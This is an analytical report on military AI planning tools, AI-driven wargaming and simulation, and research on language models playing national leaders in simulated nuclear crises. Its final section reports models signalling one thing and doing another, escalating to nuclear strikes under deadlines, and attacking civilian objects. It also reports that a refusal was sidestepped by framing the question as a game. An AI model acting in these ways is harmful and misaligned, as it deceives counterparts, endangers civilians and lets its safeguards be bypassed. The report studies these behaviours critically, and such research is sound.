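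DASH-3 doesn't show whether the tools still had trouble with cloud, because the simulation did not fully include weather and the organisers announced airfield closures and delays themselves. Ohlund said that his team observed no hallucinations, but leaving out a variable is a different kind of error. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" and found them a good starting point. Her assessment is more modest than the 97% figure and perhaps better describes how staff would use the tools.

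### Why a valid plan can be a bad one

A validity check tests whether a force could carry out a plan, including whether the aircraft have enough fuel, arrive in time and carry weapons that work on the target. A plan can pass the check and still destroy a bridge that friendly troops need the next day, or use the last long-range missiles on a minor target.

A plan's success can also depend on the enemy responding poorly. Kapanova and colleagues gave one side a fixed plan in each of 150 synthetic scenarios and let the other side respond. That side won 90% of the time when its opponent used a single random response, and 82% when its opponent picked the highest-scoring of eight responses. The simulator was very simple, and the researchers say the results are not evidence about real decisions. But the plans were the same in both cases, so checking the plans alone could not have revealed the difference.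 Some research systems, such as the one in *IFPV* (2026), therefore test candidate plans in a simulated battle before recommending one.

Other mistakes happen before anyone writes a plan. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, when staff work out what problem they have to solve. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief, which an AI judge compared with a list of requirements from military planners. In one scenario, US forces must protect Cuban civilians while their staff prepare for a possible order to overthrow the government. A good brief keeps these tasks separate, because mixing them would make the protection look like a pretext for invasion. A plan could meet every limit on fuel and timing and still make this mistake.

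The best model got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of models, briefs met 58% of the requirements that a document stated outright, but only 33% of those that called for inference. About 60% of the failures were omissions, so a reviewer who checks a brief only for false statements will miss most of them. The content filter of one model, Claude Fable 5.1, also cut off nine briefs mid-sentence without a refusal message.

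Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the military. They had no briefs written by human staff for comparison, so 62% could be better or worse than a real headquarters would score. Four trained planners who graded the same sample agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. If experts differ this much over fairly precise yes-or-no questions, they may differ at least as much over whether a DASH plan is "tactically valid". The Air Force has not said how often its judges agreed in DASH-3.

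### Joining the steps together

In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for all three decisions in a larger experiment called MASH, feeding the output of one company's software into another's. Captain Adam Sochia, quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking (an order to deal with a particular problem) and could do five or six in that time with the tool. This is one officer's impression, and his team had also had a week to practise. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that the data analysis was still under way.

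Linked tools can also pass on each other's errors. If each step is right 97% of the time, errors are independent and nobody catches them, a chain of three steps is right about 91% of the time, and a chain of all 13 battle-management steps about 67%. Real errors are not independent, and people would catch some of them, but a high score on one step is weak evidence that the finished plan is right.

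A Space Force officer led the crew in the next round, which *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covered in September. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) describes rules of engagement that changed during the battle and problems with no perfect answer. Handling such problems is closer to real planning than matching a weapon to a target, but Henley gives no figures for speed or validity.

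The gains also look smaller when the measurement covers more of the work. The software was 400 times as fast at producing weapon options in DASH-2, and Sochia's team got through taskings five or six times as fast. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises a 36% cut in planning time from Thunderforge, a project for the US Pacific and European commands. That would make planning about 1.6 times as fast. These numbers come from different tools and tasks, and the last is a sales claim, but the pattern is what one would expect if the software speeds up one step and people still have to do the others.

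### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched a larger project, Agent Network, in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little prompting, continuously search intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, as suppliers, and the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners. It says the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. MeriTalk reports that they will also support operational planning.

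In DASH, an officer asks for plans to deal with a known problem. Agent Network could also identify the problem itself, so its errors would include problems it failed to raise. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes the former software executive Vishal Sikka, who argues that language models will make things up when a task needs more computation than they can perform. This objection is weaker for agents that can work through a problem in many steps or hand a fuel calculation to ordinary software. Offices across the Pentagon are building their own agents, and a Pentagon intelligence security official outside the project said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge.

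The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing" at the launch but has published no results. In November it renamed the office in charge of the project the Super Intelligence Office and said existing programmes would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

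## Simulation: rehearsing battles and wars by machine

Staff can test a plan in a simulation before anyone carries it out. The simulated enemy can respond, and a mistake wastes only time. AI makes simulations quicker to set up and repeat, and it can also play the enemy. But a simulation only works out what follows from its assumptions about weapons, weather and people, and running it faster does not make those assumptions more accurate.

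### Three kinds of simulation

A *combat model* is a program that calculates the course of a battle. US forces widely use one named AFSIM (Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling). Before each run, specialists enter the terrain and each side's forces and tactics. The program then calculates which radar detects which aircraft and which missiles hit.

In a *human wargame*, people make the decisions during play. A Blue team usually plays the friendly side, a Red team plays the enemy, and umpires rule on the results. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight* describes two Blue teams facing a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Chinese missiles could destroy many of their aircraft on the ground at nearby bases, but keeping the aircraft out of missile range meant flying fewer sorties. A combat model can estimate the losses at each base,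 but the players had to decide which losses to accept.

In an *AI-played game*, software agents play a single role, a whole side or every side. An agent may be a language model in the role of a defence minister, or a program that has learned by trial and error which moves lead to good results.

| Kind | Who decides | What AI mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Combat model | Specialists, before the run | Set-up in plain language, more and faster runs |
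| Human wargame | Players, during the game | Preparation, umpiring, advice to players |
| AI-played game | Software agents | Opponents on demand, hundreds of games in days |

The kinds overlap in practice. Umpires in a human wargame often use a combat model to settle who won an engagement.

### From months of preparation to minutes

Computers could run combat models quickly long before the present AI boom, but setting the models up was slow. Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025) reports that a team of specialists often needs a month or more to prepare one AFSIM scenario. Kelly Diaz, who manages AI wargaming at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), said "I still can't do anything in it" after a week of AFSIM training.

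APL's answer is GenWar Sim. A player describes a move in ordinary English, a language model converts this into inputs for AFSIM, and AFSIM calculates the result. The whole process takes minutes. Because the language model only translates, AFSIM can reject any nonsensical inputs it produces. Andrew Mara, APL's head of national security analysis, said the system could not "spin off into 'I landed 16 aircraft on the moon.'"

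That protects against impossible moves, but not against a possible move that the player did not ask for. If the language model places the tankers 100 kilometres too far forward, AFSIM will accept the position and simulate a battle that follows all its rules, and a player who cannot read AFSIM's inputs may never notice the mistake.

Human wargames take even longer to prepare. Thomas Lawhead, a senior Air Force strategy official, put the preparation at six months to a year, according to Heckmann (2026), in *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming*. The game itself can last weeks, and at the end the Air Force has what he jokingly described as a "Monte Carlo" of one. (A Monte Carlo analysis runs a random process many times to see how the results vary.)

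The U.S. Air Force is building an AI-enabled wargaming system named WarMatrix. It was first used in March 2026, in a two-week wargame with more than 150 participants. U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) reports that participants played more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of the war, and that physics-based models helped determine the results. U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix*, a set of briefing slides, lists a 70% to 80% cut in development time. The slides also give 12 to 18 months for an old-style wargame, so the cut would leave roughly two and a half to five and a half months.

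### Ten thousand times faster than war

The Air Force wants WarMatrix to do much more. In November 2025 it asked companies for technology that could run simulations up to 10,000 times faster than real time, with every aircraft, ship and unit as a separate agent. The request, *HAF/A5 Advanced Wargaming and Simulation Technologies for Integrated Force Design* (U.S. Air Force, 2025), also describes software that would pause at a turning point and show the commander a summary of millions of possible continuations. *Air Force aiming to turbocharge wargaming with AI* (DefenseScoop, 2025) says the simulation should include secondary effects, such as delays to orders or supplies after a cyberattack.

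At that speed, simulating a day of war takes under nine seconds and a 30-day campaign just over four minutes. The March wargame took two weeks to cover a little over six days of war because people were discussing what to do, and faster computers will not speed that up much.

The Air Force only hoped for the 10,000-fold figure, and in April 2026 it said it did not intend to invite bids. It has since found another way to pay for the work. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists an $80 million award to the software company Code Metal for WarMatrix. According to the slides, the first software release is due in winter 2026.

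*SCEPTER*, from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, describes a programme that simulates battles with up to 10,000 agents at 10,000 to 100,000 times real time. DARPA reports reaching these speeds by simplifying the battles, for example by letting units affect only others nearby. The software searches the simplified battles for surprising courses of action. Detailed simulators and human reviewers then check a few of the best.

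### A machine on the other side

APL's other tool, SAGE, replaces human players with chatbots. In its simplest form, it simulates a meeting of the US National Security Council in which chatbots play some or all of the participants. Chatbots can also play foreign leaders, a player's staff or the umpire. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) later described a very similar tool, called GenWar TTX, with AI advisers and adversary leaders.

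One officer can therefore play a full game without assembling a team, or have the chatbots play hundreds of games against each other. James Miller, a former Pentagon official who helps direct APL, admitted that the all-AI version "loves to go off the rails". Kevin Mather, who heads the GenWar laboratory, told Defense News that "we won't remotely claim that they're making optimal decisions". Language models have improved a lot since then, so they probably play better now.

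Thunderforge is a planning project for the US Pacific and European commands. Its prototype contract combined Scale AI's agents, the defence company Anduril's software platform and Microsoft's language models (DefenseScoop, 2025). According to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, several agents examine a war plan in parallel, each from the viewpoint of a different military domain, and flag weaknesses that the planners may have missed. The Pacific command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. Defense One (2025) had reported plans to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff fight a simulated enemy.

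In a tournament that began on 1 December 2026, US Marines and other military and civilian staff play online against an AI agent from the company Strategy Robot, in battles involving drone swarms and carrier strike groups (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*). The agent uses computational game theory to adapt its plans during the game. Afterwards, players can question a language model about their own decisions. The tournament runs until 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet.

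If the agent wins 60 games out of 100, the result will barely rule out an even match, because chance alone could shift the score by about ten games either way. A much bigger win would show that the agent is better than these volunteers at Command Professional Edition, the commercial simulation they are using. Officers would have to go through the game records to find out whether its winning moves were sound tactics or exploited a quirk in how the program calculates missile hits.

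The Air Force plans to use AI on both sides of its wargames. Eliahu Niewood, who directs its studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that the tools for exploring Blue's plans "apply equally well on the 'red' side". Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that Niewood also hopes to build AI personas of commanders, partly to represent the fog of war, which he said is currently "not something we really know how to incorporate".

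### The two loops of Ender's Foundry

The Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 that made simulation one of seven priority projects. The project, called Ender's Foundry, connects simulation to operations. Its name appears to come from the 1985 novel *Ender's Game*. RealClearPolicy's *AI in an Age of Humanity* (2026) recounts the plot, in which a boy believes he is practising in a simulator and then discovers that he has been attacking real targets.

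The strategy calls for faster "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops" without defining them. In software, "dev" and "ops" usually mean development and operations, and other Pentagon plans suggest how each loop would work.

In the development loop, engineers simulate several versions of a weapon, perhaps one with a longer range and a cheaper one. They build a prototype of the most promising version, test it, and enter the measured performance into the simulation. Lawhead described this as a cycle in which the Air Force can build a prototype, fly it, break it and fix it. One cycle may take years for an aircraft and days for a software change.

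In the operations loop, staff simulate that night's mission with current information, choose a plan, carry it out and compare the result with the forecast. Lawhead said that squadrons can now plan their own missions but cannot play them out together, which he expects WarMatrix to make possible. DARPA's *DISCORD* describes a programme that implements Ender's Foundry by combining live sensor data with detailed simulation to produce tactics that change with the situation. The programme aims to give commanders a varied range of tactics, so that an enemy cannot easily predict which one they will choose. The strategy called for a first demonstration from every priority project within six months. DARPA was still accepting proposals for DISCORD on 9 July, the last day of that period, so if Ender's Foundry held its demonstration on time, another part of the project must have provided it.

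The two loops rely on different evidence. Testers on a range can measure the same weapon repeatedly under known conditions, but without a real enemy. Staff in an operation face one, but they see only the result of the plan they chose.

Suppose a simulation assumes that enemy radar crews will switch on their radars in 80% of raids, but they do so in only two of the first ten. If the assumption was wrong from the start, lowering the figure corrects it. But the crews may have learned from the first raid to keep their radars off, and they may change again as soon as the attackers do. The results of ten raids cannot show which explanation is right, and the best tactics for the eleventh depend on it.

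### Why a million runs can all be wrong

Running a simulation many times reduces one kind of error, the kind that comes from chance. If an event happens in a share *p* of runs, the typical random error after *n* independent runs is:

random error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Four times as many runs halve it, and a hundred times as many cut it to a tenth.

In a hypothetical example, three missiles attack a ship, which survives only if its interceptors stop all three. The model gives the interceptors a 90% chance of stopping each missile, so the ship survives in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of simulated cases. The real chance is only 80%, perhaps because the manufacturer tested the interceptors in calm weather, so the true survival rate is 51.2%.

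| Runs | Typical random error (points) | Range for 95% of estimates | Gap between model and reality (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 64–82% | 21.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 70–76% | 21.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 72–74% | 21.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 72.8–73.0% | 21.7 |

The two kinds of error combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Going from 100 runs to a million takes ten thousand times as much computing but reduces the total error by only about 2%, from 22.2 points to 21.7. The estimate then appears precise to a tenth of a point even though it is still wrong.

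The extra runs would be more useful for trying different assumptions. If the interceptors' chance of stopping each missile could be anywhere from 60% to 95%, the ship's chance of survival ranges from 22% to 86%. A range that wide is little help in predicting whether the ship will survive, but it shows why the navy should test the interceptors.

A search for the best plan can make a wrong model more harmful. Software that compares thousands of plans will tend to pick those that rely on whatever the model overrates, such as these interceptors. SCEPTER's second check, in more detailed simulators, should catch mistakes that come from simplifying the battle but will miss any that the simple and detailed simulators share.

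Running a simulation many times can still expose a bad assumption if somebody examines the strange results. In *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?*, Chretien (2026), a retired US Army simulation officer, describes turning a board game about military supply into a computer simulation with AI help. He found that the first version measured supply routes in straight lines, as if trucks could drive through mountains. Later runs produced "ghost trucks" and artificial stalemates. He learned more from these strange results than from the table of who won.

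### What better simulation is worth

Easily repeated practice is the safest benefit of simulation, because it does not require an accurate forecast. Diaz described players rewinding a game by one turn to retry a move that an expert had ruled unrealistic. Officers can learn from such retries even if the simulated losses are somewhat wrong. *All Players*, a 2026 notice from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), acknowledges that the department cannot rehearse and revise its war plans at the scale and speed modern war requires. It asks for a shared simulation for more than 100 players, many of them in simulated cockpits. A rival would also find it harder to observe a simulated rehearsal than a live one over the Pacific.

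Finding new tactics depends more on the model. According to *COMBAT* (2023), a page from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, DARPA started a project on AI-controlled enemy brigades that adapt because human Red teams tend to fall back on established methods. A machine that tries millions of moves may find one that no officer would have considered. Staff can then examine it without time pressure, and they lose little if most of the suggestions are useless.

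Predicting the opponent's moves would be the most valuable use of simulation and the most demanding of the model. The idea dates back to at least 2008, when USC Information Sciences Institute's *Beyond Chess* described Deep Green, a DARPA project to anticipate enemy moves and prepare options before a commander needed them. A reliable forecast would give a force decision advantage in orientation, the stage Boyd considered most important, but an unreliable one would mislead the force as enemy deception would.

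### Little data, and an enemy who reads it too

Major wars are rare, so modelers have few results to check a model against. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula pointed out to Niewood that China has not recently fought a major regional war that the United States could observe. Even simulations provide little evidence about nuclear war. Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline* notes that umpires steer many exercises away from escalation, or end them as soon as nuclear hostilities begin.

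Programs have learned to play chess superbly by playing only against themselves. This worked because the programmers had the complete rules. Nobody has the rules for how a government reacts to losing an aircraft carrier. According to Breaking Defense, a force also has far more possible next moves than a chess player, and those moves are much harder to measure. Language models can partly make up for the missing rules because they are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave in crises. But they may introduce tendencies of their own, including the tendency to escalate that *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026) discusses.

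Opponents also adapt once they see what a force does. If they can guess which simulation it uses, they may be able to predict what the simulation will recommend next. DISCORD's range of tactics is a sensible defence against predictability, but it does not help if all the tactics rest on the same mistaken view of the enemy.

False confidence may do the most damage, because it affects how people treat all the other problems. WarMatrix's calculation of a missile's flight can fairly be called "physics-based", but physics can't determine whether the enemy will fire the missile, and a commander looking at one screen may not see which results depend on other assumptions. The March wargame gave the Air Force's leaders findings on which forces to build, so a mistaken assumption could affect purchases for decades. Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at CSIS, told Defense News he feared strategic analysis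 "reduced to, 'Here is what an LLM said'". Mara describes a purpose that is more modest and easier to defend. He wants AI-played games to show people which possibilities they need to think through, and does not expect the games to find "the answer".

### What validation could look like

Validation means checking whether a model is accurate enough for a particular use. A simulation that predicts fuel consumption well may be useless for predicting a surrender, so each part of a simulation needs its own test.

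The physical parts are the easiest to test. In the ship example, roughly 85 test firings would give the navy an 80% chance of detecting that the interceptors work 80% of the time rather than 90%. Those firings would be expensive, but they could reveal an error that a million simulated attacks could not. Existing combat models have decades of such testing behind them. Intelligence Community News' *Code Metal secures DoW contract* presents the company's plan to run AI on top of these models as a way to preserve the benefit of that testing. The old tests would provide little evidence about the new AI layer, including whether it turns a player's words into the right inputs.

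Staff could test simulations of whole battles by recording their forecasts before an exercise or operation and scoring them afterwards. Events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Past wars are a poor test for language models because their training data usually includes the outcomes. The 2026 Iran war could be used to test a model whose training data ends before the war began, as long as the testers supplied only pre-war information.

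AI players need to be compared with people. Different groups of officers could play the same crisis, and researchers could check whether the agents make a similar spread of choices. The Mindgame records may help, although they will show how Americans play, not how Chinese commanders would. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes an experiment that used AI in every part of a wargame at once. Such a test can show how the parts work together, but makes it harder to tell which one caused a bad result.

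WarMatrix's logs should help investigators trace a result back to the assumption that produced it, though someone still has to check the assumption. Investigators would also need some games without AI for comparison, and these may become harder to fund because the January strategy orders a budget review of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI.

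## How language models behave when they play national leaders in a crisis

An AI-played wargame is only as good as the decisions its players make under pressure, and researchers have studied these mostly in imaginary nuclear crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the best-known test, a tournament in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The result is narrower than what many people took from it, which was that the models had used nuclear weapons 95% of the time. GPT-5.2 also almost never recommended nuclear use when other researchers asked it for advice without giving it a game to win.

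*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024 that preceded the tournament. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated, often suddenly, in games between invented countries, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Stanford HAI, an AI institute, noted in a policy brief that hardly anyone had tested language models this way before. The models in both studies are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

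### Payne's tournament

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had each model play six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two invented states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army.

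On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which didn't have to match the signal. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the number, from −95 to 1,000, that the program assigned to each one.

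The side with the higher-numbered action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Payne also added random accidents. Whenever a side took a nuclear-level action, even a warning, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. The program reported the accident only to the side that had it.

The models often did not do what they had announced. Claude kept to its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation but went beyond them in 60–70% of its more serious moves. Gemini kept to its signals only half the time. Payne calls this deception, but according to the appendix's detailed description of a turn, the opponent saw a signal only on the following turn, together with the action. If so, a false signal could affect a model's reputation but could not mislead the opponent about the accompanying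 action.

### What the 95% counts

Claude took an action numbered 450 or higher in 12 of its 14 games (86%), Gemini in 11 (79%) and GPT-5.2 in 9 (64%). Payne labels this level "tactical use", meaning smaller nuclear weapons used against military targets. A model's game against itself counts twice. The gap between Claude and GPT-5.2 is three games, so it could easily be chance.

| Hidden number | Action | Nuclear attack? |
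|---|---|---|
| 125–175 | Give a warning, move weapons forward | No |
| 250 | Set off a test explosion | No |
| 350 | Threaten the opponent's forces | No |
| 450–725 | Strike military targets | Yes |
| 850–950 | Threaten cities, prepare a final strike | No |
| 1,000 | Attack the capital and other cities | Yes |

The paper reports that both sides reached the level of nuclear signalling, which takes only a warning, in 95% of games (20 of 21). It gives the same figure for games in which at least one side took an action numbered 450 or higher. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports this second result as tactical nuclear use, and Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, likewise writes that almost all games saw battlefield nuclear weapons deployed. But actions 850 and 950 are threats, so a side that went straight from conventional war to threatening cities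 would count as having used tactical weapons without firing one. The 95% figure is therefore correct for mutual signalling but only an upper limit for nuclear attacks.

It also doesn't measure how often a model made such a choice. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model took actions at this level at most 11% of the time. Both kinds of figure can be right because a long game gives a model many chances to make the choice. If a side had an 11% chance on every turn, it would reach the level at least once in about 85% of 16-turn games, and games lasted roughly 16 turns on average.

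The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which the models were told that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". The other two cases came from the accident rule, which raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000. The LessWrong post objects that accidents could only make an action more severe and that the published totals include them. The 46 accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The objection is fair in GPT-5.2's case, because Payne writes in one place that the model "proved willing" to reach 1,000 and in another that it never chose to. One useful finding from the rule is that no model ever told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, although the instructions prompted the models to consider doing so.

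No model made a concession in any of the 329 turns, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. The game's rules partly explain this. A side lost territory if it gave way while the other pressed on, the game had no way to record a settlement, and the score did not count the dead. In several scenarios, the models were also told that backing down would lose them allies or invite new challenges. Still, a symbolic gesture would have lost hardly any more territory than the mild actions the models did take, so it is odd that none of them tried one.

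Nuclear moves rarely made the other side back down. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but in Payne's paper that figure covers every nuclear-level move, including warnings. After actions numbered 450 or higher, opponents de-escalated 18% of the time by one of his counts and 14% by another.

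### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when whoever held more territory would win. Half of those twelve ended in an outright victory well before the deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17% of its games and lost all four against other models. With one, it reached 450 in every game and won six out of eight. In a race for mineral rights that ended on turn 15, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", and won with a limited nuclear strike.

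GPT-5.2's earlier restraint left its opponents unprepared when it escalated. Near the end of one 12-turn game, Claude led by almost four points and interpreted that restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Unlike GPT-5.2, Claude did worse with a deadline, winning two of six games compared with all six without one.

The change in GPT-5.2 is unlikely to be due to chance. It reached 450 in one of six games without a deadline and all eight games with one, and a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. But the deadline may not be the only cause, as Payne acknowledges, because the scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming. One described an imminent nuclear attack, and another described a plot to overthrow the government and included the statement that "all options must be considered".

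The deadline also ended the game, so a strike on the last turn brought no retaliation. A real leader who attacks at a deadline has to face the enemy's response. Payne's recommendation to test models both with and without time pressure does not depend on this detail. Anyone who had seen GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have thought it too passive. Playing against itself, it went 40 turns without either side escalating beyond a nuclear warning.

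### Asking the question differently

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, tested how models respond to crises using written scenarios instead of a game, so the models had no opponent to beat or territory to win. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation. Eight models answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a named country and picked one of five responses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

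Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. These results are consistent with Payne's finding that models readily make nuclear threats, but not with the impression that they are quick to use nuclear weapons.

The answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sound analysis, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. When the prompt also said that the country's survival was at stake and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike,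 the rate rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) prompted nine models in different languages to advise a nuclear-armed country on a single move against an opponent without nuclear weapons. The instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win and that a launch would guarantee victory without retaliation, but did not mention civilians. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. When the two sides were level, the rates were 93% in English and 17% in Japanese.

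Touchent then kept the instructions in English and changed only the language in which Sonnet had to reason. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. It had launched in 40% of runs in the same situation before, and the only addition was an order to write out all the analysis in English, which suggests how much wording matters.

Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on the victims. In the original English runs, Sonnet launched in one of the 13 where its reasoning used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. But using Japanese did not reliably prevent launches, since five of the nine models launched in at least two-thirds of runs in every language. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more restrained in Japanese when its side was winning, but it launched in every French and Portuguese run.

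GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, with very different results.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Reached 450 in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Win outright, or hold more territory at a deadline of 12–20 turns | Reached 450 in 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | Choose one move, with orders to win | Launched in 100% of runs |
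| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses, with no score | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

Part of the difference arises because one study counts games and another counts answers. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2% of its decisions would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. That is higher than GPT-5.2's rate without a deadline but far below its rate with one.

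### Civilian targets

A model that never recommends a nuclear strike may still recommend unlawful conventional strikes, and choosing conventional targets is much closer to what decision-support systems do now. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so an armed force's choice between these models affects how much legal risk it accepts.

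The models also tolerated more harm as a crisis went on. On Drinkall's scale of simulated civilian casualties, the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models may have become less careful to avoid harming civilians, or the worsening war may only have led them to heavier attacks. All three were general-purpose models with no military adaptation, and they are now old. A developer could train a newer model to refuse civilian targets, and a buyer could use Drinkall's measures to check whether the training had worked.

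### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' failure to de-escalate to their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer authors have written about how to stop a war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, to make their threats believable. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the training data.

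League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the rules of the game lead AI players to escalate. The two analysts, who work at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players act out a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players avoided war, even after the analysts gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons. The analysts then gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons. Each version had only a few runs. The games also differed from Payne's in that players could write their own moves instead of picking from a list.

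Payne puts more weight on each model's training. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers. Payne suggests that this made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that a looming defeat could overcome this reluctance.

None of these explanations is enough alone. Strategic literature does not make models escalate regardless of the situation, since they did not do so in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios. The rules do not decide everything either, because in the same game without a deadline, Claude's median peak was about 850 and GPT-5.2's was 175.

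League and Dawson left open whether the list of moves or the stated goal made the difference, and the other experiments help answer that. Jensen and colleagues also gave their models a list, and nuclear use was very rare. Touchent gave models a list and told them to win, and most launched nuclear weapons. The goal therefore looks more important than the list, although the studies also differ in other ways. League and Dawson propose a direct test in which one fixed model plays one scenario a few hundred times, with and without a list and with and without a set goal. The test would be cheap and would show how much of the escalation in earlier studies came from how researchers designed the games.

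### From a game to a war

Payne's scoring makes the tournament a poor guide to how crises end. Every game had a winner because the rules allowed almost no other result. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations in which models mostly kept nuclear use limited and the crisis usually ended in a stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining.

The models may also have treated the crisis as fiction. Claude justified one attack on the grounds that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", which treats the scenario's text as the rules of a game. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but answered when the question was presented as a move in a board game. A model may therefore be much more cautious when it believes the question is real. But a test that gets answers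 only by presenting the question as a game cannot measure that caution, and a user could get around it the same way.

Wargames also push human players towards action, as League and Dawson note, though the effect is milder. The models have the added weakness of sometimes repeating history when they should respond to the state of the game. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before.

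The models are also out of date. Claude Sonnet 4 was already nine months old when Payne published, and developers have since replaced all three models. Newer models might be more or less restrained, and finding out requires new tests. The percentages for particular models have therefore lost most of their value, but researchers can reuse the methods.

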